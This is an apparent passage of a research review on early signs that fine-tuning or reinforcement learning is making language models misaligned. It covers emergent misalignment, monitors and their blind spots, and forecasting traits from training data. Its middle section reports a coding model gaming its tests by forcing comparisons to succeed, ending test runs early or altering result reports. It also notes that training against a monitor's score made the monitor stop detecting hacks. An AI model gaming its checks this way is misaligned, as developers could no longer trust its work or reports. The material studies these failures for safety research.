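The researchers found no comparable fix for models that were misaligned at the start. The monitor never raised an alarm for these models at any threshold they chose, probably because it had learned to detect a move away from good behaviour, which these models had made before the measurements began. Recalibration helped little. It led to constant alarms at the usual threshold, and at thresholds high enough to avoid them, the monitor missed at least a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints. A developer who fine-tunes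 a model from an outside source should therefore test its behaviour first, because the monitor could stay silent even if the model were already misaligned.

A signal may stop tracking a trait once developers use it as a training target. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalised internal features linked to misalignment, but the misalignment returned under longer training.

### A sharp turn in a very small adapter

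How much warning is possible also depends on whether misalignment builds up slowly or begins suddenly. Better measurements could catch a slow build-up while it is still at a low level. To get warning of a sudden start, a developer would need some other quantity that changes first.

Turner and colleagues reported a sudden transition in 2025, using the smallest possible adapter. With a rank of one, the adapter's matrix $A$ has a single row $\mathbf{a}$ and $B$ a single column $\mathbf{b}$, so the term it adds to the output is

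$$BAx = (\mathbf{a} \cdot x)\,\mathbf{b}$$

The adapter computes one number from the input and adds that multiple of $\mathbf{b}$ to the output. It therefore changes the model's activations at that point only along the direction of $\mathbf{b}$, which researchers can track from one training step to the next. Turner and colleagues saw this direction rotate sharply during training and linked the rotation to a transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour.

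Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They measured how sharply the adapter vector $\mathbf{v}$ turns at step $t$ by comparing its position five steps earlier and five steps later:

$$c_t = \cos\left(\mathbf{v}_{t-5} - \mathbf{v}_t,\; \mathbf{v}_{t+5} - \mathbf{v}_t\right)$$

A value of −1 means the vector is moving in a straight line, and +1 means it has reversed. The formula uses a later position, so the turn becomes visible only five steps after it happens.

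Rao and colleagues trained the model on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. In the first phase the vector turned sharply at about step 200, but this did not match how the misalignment scores changed. In the later phases the vector swung back and forth throughout, with no isolated turn, whether the training data were safe or risky. They conclude that these signatures do not consistently track misalignment.

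Their evidence is limited because they used only one base model and compared the turn in the rank-one adapter with misalignment scores from a much larger adapter of rank 32. Turner and colleagues may still be right about their own runs. But a useful signal has to work in more than one laboratory's runs, and a developer who had treated the turn at step 200 as an alarm would have learned little from it.

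Rao and colleagues also corrected one of their own results. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure the misaligned model, and further training on risky advice no longer made it misaligned. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

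The model may have learned to give bad advice mainly in short answers, though they did not test this. If so, the long safe examples would have made the trait conditional without removing it. Even if this explanation is wrong, answer length could also confound an internal monitor. If the harmful training answers are consistently shorter than the harmless ones, a regressor may learn to detect training on short answers instead of misalignment.

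### Misalignment that appears after the task is learned

Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) looked for the onset of misalignment in much larger models. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on insecure code, and a twin of each on secure code. At each checkpoint they gave both twins 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and collected three completions of each sentence. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They counted a model as misaligned if its average score was significantly lower than its twin's.

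Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both of their training runs: DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, and Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion. Three others did so in one run. For each of the seven affected runs, the researchers found the last checkpoint with no significant difference between the twins, and measured how much of the insecure-coding task the model had learned by then:

| Model | Last "safe" step, out of 40 | Task learned by then |
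|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 1 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 2 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, run 1 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, run 2 | 12 | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

The average is 93%. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment results from overtraining, and that developers can usually avoid it by stopping once the model has learned its task. If they are right, developers can treat a plateau in task performance as a warning that further training will add risk and little benefit.

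"Late" here means late relative to learning the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 had nearly finished learning to write insecure code after a fifth of its training, and it became misaligned during the remaining four-fifths.

The word "safe" is also too strong, because a difference can be real without being statistically significant. In its other run, Llama-3.1-70B finished 0.99 points below its twin with a p-value of 0.051, just above the cut-off of 0.05, so it counted as unaffected, whereas Qwen3-235B counted as misaligned with a difference of 1.02. The search for the last safe checkpoint worked backwards from the end of training and stopped at the first non-significant result, so one noisy measurement could make the onset look later than it was.

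A further test suggests that one of the safe checkpoints already had a conditional trait. Under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped version of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the version trained on secure code. But the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned one. In that model, the onset at step 12 or 24 was only when ordinary prompts began to reveal the trait.

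### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, including the smallest. On average, the misalignment appeared after the models had learned 38.6% of the task, compared with 93% for insecure code, and stopping training early could never prevent it while preserving 90% of the task. They point out that reckless medical advice is close in meaning to test questions about harm and safety, whereas insecure code is not. Rao and colleagues trained on advice, as did most of the runs in which Nghiem and colleagues saw misalignment, so an early onset is to be expected in those studies.

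Susceptibility also varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code affected larger models more (a correlation of 0.67), mainly because of those with about 200 billion weights or more. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size among eight models, but their largest had 70 billion weights, so the two results are compatible. Their most susceptible model had 14 billion weights. The least susceptible, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, possibly because its unusual design let the adapters modify the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. A failure to find misalignment may therefore result from a training method that doesn't suit the model.

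Adapter size strongly affects the misalignment rate, even within one model. When Nghiem and colleagues varied the rank in a separate experiment, the average rate rose from 7% at rank 4 to 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128. Everything a rank-one adapter learns is encoded in a single vector, so a change of strategy may appear as a visible turn in that vector. A larger adapter could spread the same change over many directions, none of which turns sharply.

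The studies also measure time differently. A training step covered 128 examples for Schreiber and Goldstein but only 8 for Rao and colleagues, so a lead of 10 steps would be 1,280 examples in the first experiment and 80 in the second. Zhang and colleagues compared misalignment with training loss instead of steps. In most of their runs, on Qwen and Phi-4 models, misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss fell. For example, if each halving of the loss adds the same amount of misalignment, and the loss falls from 1.6 to 0.1, then three of the four halvings are over when the loss reaches 0.2. At that point, the fall is 93% complete and three quarters of the misalignment has appeared. Misalignment therefore grew gradually in these runs, with no long period in which the models learned the task safely. Zhang and colleagues also tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice,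 and found none that gave clearly better alignment at the same or lower loss.

A pass-or-fail score can also make a steady change look sudden, and Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if its alignment score fell below 30 out of 100. But this can't explain every sudden onset. Schreiber and Goldstein used average scores and still found a fairly sudden onset in one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, where the gap between the twins stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply.

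Runs like that one would be the best place to look for advance warning, because the model spent eight large steps, about 1,000 examples, learning its task before its behaviour on ordinary prompts changed. Schreiber and Goldstein did not measure activations, so it is unknown whether such measurements would have changed during those steps, or whether they would have changed just as much in the matching model trained on secure code.

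## A coding model that learns to exploit its tests

In reinforcement learning too, a model can train for a long time before its bad behaviour becomes common. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, measured what a coding model learned during that time. The model began exploiting its tests regularly after 164 steps, but it could explain how such exploits work about 60 steps earlier. The researchers call this knowledge PRIME and propose it as an early warning of reward hacking.

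### Exploitable tests and complete tests

The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, has 14 billion weights and trained on about 3,200 competition problems. Its reward for each program was the share of tests the program passed. The tests were incomplete, and a program could exploit them by making every comparison with the correct answer succeed, ending the test run before any checks ran, or altering the report of the results. The model saw only the problem statement, so it had to find these exploits by trial and error.

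A second, complete set of tests showed whether each program solved its problem, but these results did not count towards the reward. The researchers call a program a hack if it scores at least 80% on the exploitable tests and below 10% on the complete ones.

During training, the pass rate on the exploitable tests rose to 86%. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while hacks rose to about 65% of the model's programs. A developer who watched only the reward would have missed this decline, because the reward kept rising.

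### Three abilities, measured in three ways

PRIME combines three abilities: judging whether a program solves the problem, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and exploit reasoning, which is identifying a specific way for a program to pass the tests without solving the problem.

The researchers looked for these abilities in the reasoning that the model wrote before each program during training. They also showed each checkpoint a problem and a finished program, and asked it one question per ability. The problems and programs were the same at every checkpoint, so any change in the answers came from the model. Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the reasoning and the answers from 0 to 5. When the researchers reduced the grades to high or low, the two graders agreed in 94% of cases, and people who checked a sample agreed with them in 92%.

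For the third method, the researchers recorded activations at the last token of each direct question, before the model began to answer. They found a direction for each ability by comparing the step-200 activations for questions whose answers were graded high (4 or 5) with those for questions whose answers were graded low (0 or 1). They then measured every checkpoint's activations along that direction.

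The abilities appeared in the same order in the activations and in the answers. The table gives the step at which each one passed the researchers' threshold:

| Ability | In the activations | In answers to direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting what the tests accept | 43 | 47 |
| Exploit reasoning | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking began at about step 164. The researchers define its start as the first time at least 25% of the model's programs were hacks in two evaluations in a row.

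About a third of the exploit mechanisms that the model could identify when asked directly were missing from its written reasoning during training. A monitor that read only the reasoning would therefore have underestimated what the model knew.

### A forecast from the combined score

To combine the three abilities, the researchers took a fixed set $D$ of hacks and calculated the share for which a checkpoint's answers earned at least 4 on all three questions:

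$$\Phi_t = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[C_{i,t} \ge 4,\; P_{i,t} \ge 4,\; E_{i,t} \ge 4\right]$$

Here $C$, $P$ and $E$ are the grades for judging correctness, predicting the tests and exploit reasoning at step $t$, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. On average over the runs, this score passed 0.35 at about step 124, which gives a lead time of 164 − 124 = 40 steps. Sustained hacking began sooner after higher scores, within about 20 steps after a score of 0.55 but more than 60 steps after a score of 0.15.

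Two quantities that both rise during training can look related when they aren't. Beigi and colleagues therefore compared checkpoints that were hacking at similar rates. They sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset of sustained hacking by combined score and current hack rate, and looked up the hack rate 20 steps later:

| Combined score | Under 5% hacks now | 5–15% hacks now | 15–30% hacks now |
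|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Twenty steps later, checkpoints that had shown almost no hacking but had a high score were hacking at a rate of 37%, compared with 25% for low-scoring checkpoints that had started with far more hacks. The score therefore carried information that a rough measurement of the hack rate did not.

A more precise measurement of the hack rate might have worked as well as the score. The "under 5%" column would include both a checkpoint with a 0.1% hack rate and one with a 4% rate. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model produces, and the second checkpoint produces 40 times as many hacks. If most of the high-scoring checkpoints in that column were near 4% and most of the low-scoring ones near 0.1%, the hack rate alone could explain much of the difference. It probably wouldn't explain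 all of it, because *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) compared many reinforcement learning runs and found that a model with a higher initial hack rate sometimes took longer to reach widespread hacking.

The 200 checkpoints also provide much less evidence than 200 independent cases would, because neighbouring checkpoints in a run are similar. The score still needs testing, with a threshold fixed in advance, on new runs that include controls where the model trains on complete tests from the start.

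### Hacking before the official onset

By the time hacking counts as "sustained", a quarter of the model's programs are hacks. The paper includes a much earlier example at step 40, which was 63 steps before exploit reasoning passed its threshold. The model answered a sorting problem by returning an object that would count as equal to any answer, and its reasoning treated this as a correct solution. By step 140, it was using the same exploit while acknowledging that this didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests.

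The same change occurred across a fixed set of hacks. When the researchers asked the model about them, it defended 82% as correct in its reasoning at step 40 and 14% at step 200.

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, saw a similar order in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that they fine-tuned on examples of exploits. The early exploits looked accidental, and only later ones looked deliberate. The researchers searched the model's reasoning behind its successful exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, the reasoning contained no such words in 62.5% of 56 exploits. By checkpoint 44, that had fallen to 16.7% of 192.

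Exploit reasoning may therefore develop as a result of hacking. A model would first find an exploit by chance, reward would reinforce it, and with repetition the model would learn to describe what it is doing. If so, exploit reasoning can still be used to predict that hacking is about to become widespread, but not to predict the first hacks, because it appears after them.

The lead of 40 steps also depends on the 25% threshold. Deng and colleagues define onset as a hack rate of 50%. In the PRIME experiment the rate was still about 40% at step 180, so their definition would lengthen the lead to more than 56 steps. A threshold of 1% would shorten it, perhaps to zero.

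A threshold of 1% would be practical here. Beigi and colleagues set aside about 450 problems for testing checkpoints. If 1% of a model's programs were hacks, one attempt at each problem would produce at least one hack about 99% of the time, and the complete tests would confirm it. Many developers have no complete tests, or would use them for the reward if they had them, but calculating the combined score also requires known hacks, which Beigi and colleagues identified with the complete tests. The fairest comparison for the score is therefore a direct count of hacks that uses the same knowledge and computing budget.

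### Knowing how to exploit a test is not a tendency to do it

The direct questions are a behavioural test, because the model writes answers and a grader scores them. The forecast is therefore evidence for a better behavioural test, and it doesn't show that developers need to look inside the model. This makes the method easier to use, because anyone who can send prompts to a checkpoint can ask the questions during training without first finding a direction in the activations.

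The grades don't fully measure the abilities they are named after. The grading instructions reward a clear assessment with specific reasons, and the graders don't see whether the program passed any tests. A model that confidently defends a hack as correct could therefore get full marks for judging correctness. This may be why that ability passed its threshold at step 27, although the model was still defending most hacks at step 40. The combined score is less affected, because a high grade for exploit reasoning requires explaining how the program could pass the tests and still fail the task.

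The questions also prompt the model to look for exploits. One mentions a "limited proxy evaluator" that might accept the program, and another asks for a mechanism that would let the program pass despite failing the task. A model can answer such questions well without ever looking for exploits on its own, and people who use a model to review code would want it to answer them well.

Experiments with other models support the distinction. At the end of training, Llama 3 8B Instruct had a higher combined score than the 14-billion-weight Qwen model (0.82 compared with 0.78) but a lower hack rate (48% compared with 65%). A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights had a score of only 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%. In these experiments, models without the ability hacked little, but greater ability did not always lead to more hacking. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety training may prevent some hacking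 by models that are capable of it.

### What happened when the reward changed

The strongest evidence that the model had changed in a lasting way comes from an experiment in which the researchers switched the reward. At about step 180, when the hack rate was 40% and the combined score was 0.74, they copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward, without telling the model about the change.

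Some copies of the model trained on tests with two of the three weaknesses repaired. These copies shifted to the remaining weakness, which they used in 85% to 91% of their hacks. Their reasoning about how to exploit it increased 12 to 17 steps before their use of it did. The model had therefore learned more than a single fixed exploit. Because these copies were already hacking, the increase in reasoning preceded a change of method, not the start of hacking.

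The researchers trained another copy with the complete tests as its reward. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but its combined score barely moved, ending at 0.71. After 80 steps, the researchers switched a copy trained this way back to the exploitable tests. Its hack rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run.

Another copy of the model received random rewards. Over 70 steps its combined score fell from 0.74 to about 0.15, so the ability is not permanent. But random rewards may have damaged the model's answers more generally, in which case the fall would be weak evidence that it lost knowledge of exploits.

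A high score seems to predict widespread hacking only when the reward still favours hacking. The score stayed above 0.7 under the complete tests, and also in a copy whose tests had all three known weaknesses repaired. A developer who used the score as an alarm would have kept getting warnings after repairing the tests.

### Faster relearning as a test for a prepared trait

A prepared trait, strictly defined, is one that the model does not yet show. Hacking was instead a rare trait, because the model still hacked 3% of the time after 80 steps on the complete tests. The experiment can show whether the model was closer to widespread hacking than one would expect from its 3% rate alone.

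The comparison of 22 steps with 164 exaggerates this, because the two counts start from different hack rates. Suppose training multiplies the odds of a hack by the same factor at every step. If the hack rate rises from 3% to 25% in 22 steps, the odds double about every 6.4 steps. At that speed, a model that started at 0.1% would need about 54 steps to reach 25%, even if it differed only in its starting rate.

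The original run is a fairer comparison. Its checkpoints with under 5% hacks and a high combined score reached an average of 37% hacks in 20 steps, so hacking returned in the retrained model no faster than it had first risen from a similar position. The correct reward seems to have returned the model only to roughly where it was just before hacking took off. This supports the idea of a prepared trait, since low-scoring checkpoints that also had under 5% hacks reached only 5% after 20 steps.

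A decisive test would compare two checkpoints that both hack 3% of the time, one with a high combined score and one with a low score. Researchers could train both on the exploitable tests. If the high-scoring checkpoint reached a 25% hack rate much sooner in repeated runs, the initial hack rate could not explain the difference.

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, has used controls of this kind. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that language models that had unlearned Korean or arithmetic relearned it faster when fine-tuned than models retrained from scratch without that knowledge. The researchers then trained a new, randomly initialised network to imitate an unlearned model. The copy behaved like the unlearned model but relearned much more slowly, which suggests that the difference came from something inside the original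 that did not show in its outputs.

It is also important to check that the rest of the model still works, because fast recovery means little in a model that has lost its other abilities. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) gave unlearned models five examples of what they had forgotten. Models treated with two of the unlearning methods recovered sooner than models retrained without the forgotten data. Those treated with a third method also recovered within four or five epochs, but their accuracy on the data they should have retained was 0%.

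Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, studied how long such hidden knowledge lasts. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with known grammar rules, then continued training on text that used only half of the rules. The models soon stopped using the other half, but when those rules appeared in a text, they could still interpret them and use them to predict what came next. The models' internal representations of the missing rules deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training. This fits the result after 80 steps on the complete tests and suggests that much longer correct training might remove the ability, though Beigi and colleagues did not test this.

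### What the activations add

The activation measurements passed their thresholds 4 to 7 steps before the answers to direct questions did. A developer could not have used even this small lead during the run, because the activations first showed exploit reasoning at step 96 and the researchers did not find the directions to measure until step 200.

The directions seem to correspond to the abilities. They separated high-graded from low-graded answers with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 on questions not used to find them, while directions from shuffled labels performed near chance. They also detected abilities that the model showed in its answers but not in its reasoning during training.

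Removing all three directions from the activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions or a direction for success at coding. Accuracy on coding problems without tests to exploit fell only slightly, from 61% to 59%, whereas removing the coding-success direction reduced it to 44%.

The directions therefore contribute somewhat to hacking, but they affect more than their names imply. Removing them also led to fewer programs that passed the exploitable tests by solving part of the problem, and more that failed outright. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the directions affect how the model adapts its programs to the tests in general, and they don't recommend removing them as a clean remedy for hacking.

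The intervention also came when the model was already hacking often, so it doesn't show that the early changes in activations helped cause the later hacking. To test that, researchers would have to suppress the directions from about step 100, before hacking became common.

### The link with misalignment outside coding

Beigi and colleagues also asked each checkpoint the emergent misalignment questions from Betley and colleagues. These questions don't involve coding. Checkpoints with higher combined scores gave more misaligned answers (rank correlation 0.87), and the score began to rise about 45 steps before the misalignment did.

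The correlation is weak evidence because both quantities increased during training, as did many others. The step number might have predicted misalignment nearly as well. Beigi and colleagues argue that the 45-step lead rules out a shared trend, but two unrelated quantities can start to rise at different times. The evidence would be stronger if, among checkpoints with the same amount of training, those with higher scores later became more misaligned.

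The link may also be specific to this setting. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes two larger open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, that learned to hack reliably in a wide range of coding environments. The tendency spread only partially to new situations, such as cheating at chess, and the models did not become egregiously misaligned. A high PRIME score in a new model would be a reason to test for broader misalignment, but it would not reliably predict it.

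### Monitors that catch hacking as it happens

Several groups have since built activation monitors for reward hacking, and some are very accurate. These monitors detect hacks while a model is writing them, but none has yet predicted from an earlier checkpoint that hacking would become common.

The monitor that comes closest to detecting reward hacking before it appears in behaviour is from November 2026. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) wanted a monitor that developers could prepare before hacking became common. They started with GPT-OSS-20B and had Claude Sonnet 5 write 1,035 examples of reasoning and code. In about half, the writer carries out an exploit, and in the rest it rejects one or never considers it. The researchers recorded GPT-OSS-20B's activations as it read these examples, so it did not have to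 produce any hacks itself.

The monitor uses representational effective theory, which aims to describe a network's changing activations with far fewer numbers, much as temperature describes a gas without tracking every molecule. One small network, $f$, compresses the activations up to token $t$ into 128 numbers, $z_t = f(h_{1:t})$. A second network predicts $z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$, so the summary tends to keep information that helps predict what comes next. The researchers also trained the first of the 128 numbers to indicate hacking and converted it into a score between 0 and 1.

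They then froze the monitor and applied it to a version of GPT-OSS-20B after 360 steps of reinforcement learning on exploitable coding tests. On 553 responses, it separated hacking tokens from others with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged every response that contained a hack and raised 14 false alarms. A grader found reasoning about exploits in ten of those 14. The alarm threshold was exploratory, and the results are not entirely free of hindsight because the researchers who designed the instructions for the examples had already read some of the later model's responses.

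This monitor avoids a problem with the PRIME directions because it was ready before the training that made hacking common. But it recognised hacks only when the later model was producing them. The original model had also produced five hacks in 1,995 responses (0.25%), compared with 970 from the later model. Reinforcement learning amplified a rare trait that had already appeared in a large enough behavioural test.

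The monitor can still help reduce hacking. Steering the later model's activations towards lower hacking scores reduced hacks from 37.5% to zero on 64 problems. It preserved all 12 correct solutions and added two, although more responses ended without an answer. In a separate experiment, the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning from the start and penalised hacks that the monitor detected. Hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps, but a simpler linear probe worked about as well. When they instead trained the model directly to lower the monitor's score, the original monitor eventually stopped detecting known hacks. A developer who trains a model directly on a monitor's score may therefore no longer be able to use that monitor to detect hacking.

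In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, describes probes for much larger open models. Goodfire found hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three sets of tasks, using a broad definition that includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions. It reports that the probes catch hacks missed by monitors that read the models' written reasoning. The probes could let a developer stop a hack in progress or find faulty training tasks, but these models already hack so often that the probes come much too late to warn that the trait is emerging.

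*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, March 2026) reports signals of reward hacking that "emerge early" in a response, rather than early in training. The researchers fine-tuned three small open models on either ordinary instructions or examples of reward hacking, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions by their activations. The classifier then estimated the probability of hacking at each token. In Llama the signal was strongest near the beginning of the written reasoning, whereas in Qwen it rose towards the end, so the timing of the warning depends on the model.

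Wilhelm and colleagues also tested the classifier on models trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples. Its average score generally rose with the share of hacking data. As with OpenAI's mixtures of good and bad advice, each mixture produced a separate finished model, so the rise doesn't show whether the classifier could detect hacking before it appeared in behaviour. The classifier may also have partly learned to recognise which data a model was trained on, much as probes can detect the situation a model is in instead of the action it is about to take.

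An obvious next experiment would combine the two approaches from the start of a training run. Researchers could prepare Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor on the original model. At each checkpoint during reinforcement learning, they could then apply the monitor, ask the PRIME questions and count actual hacks in a large sample of answers. If the monitor's score on honest answers rose before the number of hacks did, developers could use it as an internal early warning during training.

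## Forecasts made before fine-tuning begins

Some researchers try to forecast, before fine-tuning begins, which traits it will give a model. They can examine only the training data and the original model, so a correct forecast shows that training on the data tends to produce the trait, not that the model already had it.

### Comparing training answers with the model's own

One method starts from a persona vector. Anthropic compares each answer in the training data with the answer the model itself would give, and measures how far apart the two are along the trait direction. This is the projection difference. For a dataset of $N$ prompts, it is

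$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\bar{\mathbf{h}}(x_i, y_i) - \bar{\mathbf{h}}(x_i, y_i')\right]\cdot \mathbf{d}$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ the training answer and $y_i'$ the model's own answer. The term $\bar{\mathbf{h}}(x, y)$ is the model's average activation over the tokens of an answer, and $\mathbf{d}$ is the trait direction, scaled to length one. All the activations come from the model before fine-tuning.

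The model's own answer matters because training changes a model only where the data differ from what it would already write. Suppose the answers in one dataset average 3.0 along the sycophancy direction, and the model's own answers to the same prompts average 2.8. In a second dataset the figures are 2.0 and 0.5. The second dataset should increase the model's sycophancy more, even though its answers are less sycophantic than the first's, because they differ more from the model's own (by 1.5 compared with 0.2).

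Anthropic tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using datasets that induce evil, sycophancy or hallucination. Some do so indirectly, such as a dataset of wrong answers to maths problems that strengthened all three traits. Across the datasets, the projection difference predicted well how strongly a model would show each trait after fine-tuning. However, the researchers created these datasets to produce marked changes, and the smaller differences between ordinary datasets are probably harder to forecast.

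The same calculation, applied to a single example, estimates how much training on it would strengthen the trait. Anthropic ranked examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, and fine-tuned models on the highest-ranked examples, the lowest-ranked examples or a random selection. The highest-ranked examples produced more of the trait than random ones, and the lowest-ranked typically produced less. This was still true after a language model removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Some requests for romantic or sexual role-play scored high for sycophancy, and some answers to vague questions scored high for hallucination. The researchers trained on groups of examples, so the result supports the ranking on average, not the score of any one example.

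Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, made forecasts without choosing the traits in advance. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Before training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a widely used set of such pairs, they used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of features that were more active in the preferred answers, and from these they forecast how training would change the model. The forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups later changed, or 58% when the forecasts were specific to certain kinds of prompt. Both percentages were measured on prompts from Dolci, so the forecasts may be less accurate for unfamiliar prompts. The researchers also noticed that many preferred answers complied with unsafe requests,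 and after training the model scored lower on a safety test.

### Injecting a dataset into the untouched model

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast traits that no reader could find in the training data. They used subliminal learning, an effect in which a model acquires a preference by training on answers that never mention it. For example, researchers instruct a model to love pandas, have it write answers on other subjects, and remove any that reveal the preference. A second model trained on the remaining answers may still come to prefer pandas.

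The researchers call the forecasting task Data2Behavior. Their method runs each training example through the untouched model, records the activations at the last token, and averages them at each layer $l$:

$$\mathbf{h}_f^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}_i^{(l)}$$

The untouched model then answers test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, while the researchers add this average to its activations at every layer:

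$$\tilde{\mathbf{a}}^{(l)} = \mathbf{a}^{(l)} + \alpha\,\mathbf{h}_f^{(l)}$$

The forecast is the share of answers that mention pandas. The method is a form of steering, but the vector is a plain average rather than a difference between two sets of examples, so it contains everything the training examples have in common, along with any trace of the hidden preference.

The table compares the forecasts with what happened when the researchers fine-tuned the models:

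| Model | Preference | Before | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | New York | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Pandas | 1.6% | 23.2% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | New York | 15.2% | 38.6% | 17.4% |
| Gemma-3-12b-it | Pandas | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
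| Gemma-3-12b-it | New York | 2.6% | 3.6% | 4.2% |

A keyword search and a GPT-4o judge found nothing suspicious in any of the datasets, so the injected average does carry information that these checks miss. It gave the right direction in six of the eight cases, but the preference rose in seven, so always forecasting a rise would have done better. The choice of $\alpha$ also biased the forecasts upwards, because Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and kept the value with the strongest effect among those that left the answers coherent. But when they gave the method ordinary control data for Qwen3-14B, it forecast no notable change, which was correct for three of the four preferences.

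The exception was New York, where the method failed badly. Qwen3-14B's preference for the city fell from 75.8% to 3.4% after training on the pro-New York data, but it also fell to 0.8% after training on the control data. Most of the fall therefore came from fine-tuning in general, and injecting the average did not reproduce that effect.

The Reagan forecast had the right direction but was far too low. Using more data barely raised it. With $\alpha$ at 1, an average over 4 examples gave a forecast of 15.6%, and an average over 256 gave 16.6%. Raising $\alpha$ to 3 pushed the model towards repetitive nonsense. A likely reason is that training makes thousands of small adjustments, each accounting for the earlier ones, whereas the injection has to produce the whole effect in a single step.

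Wang and colleagues also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would respond unsafely to 200 attack prompts. The original rate was 40.75%. They correctly forecast a rise for all four training datasets, but not which would be the most harmful:

| Training data | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, some about safety | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Harmless instructions, none about safety | 52.10% | 44.85% |
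| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

A developer who used these forecasts to choose the safest dataset would have chosen insecure code, which was the second worst.

A preference forecast took 7 to 12 minutes on a single chip, while fine-tuning took 28 minutes to two hours. The time saved is modest for models of this size, which a developer could simply train and test, but it could matter in larger runs. Every training example in these tests came from the biased source. Developers are more likely to have a mixture of biased and ordinary data, which the researchers leave to future work.

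### Forecasts that allow for ordinary drift

The New York failure shows that a forecast needs a baseline for what any fine-tuning would do. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes such a baseline in its benchmark of more than 5,000 questions. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase one kind of failure, such as deception, and by more than harmless fine-tuning changes it in the same model. To find the answers, the researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and gave them multiple-choice tests for 16 kinds of failure.

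Their best forecaster has an AI auditor read the training data and report any harmful patterns. A language model then rates how consistently the data push towards each failure. A simple statistical model combines the rating for the failure in question, the highest rating for any failure, how often the failure emerged in other runs, and how often the original model already chose misaligned answers. On new datasets and the five most capable models, which the researchers had held back, the forecaster achieved an AUROC of 0.801. Leading AI models that received only the question and a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

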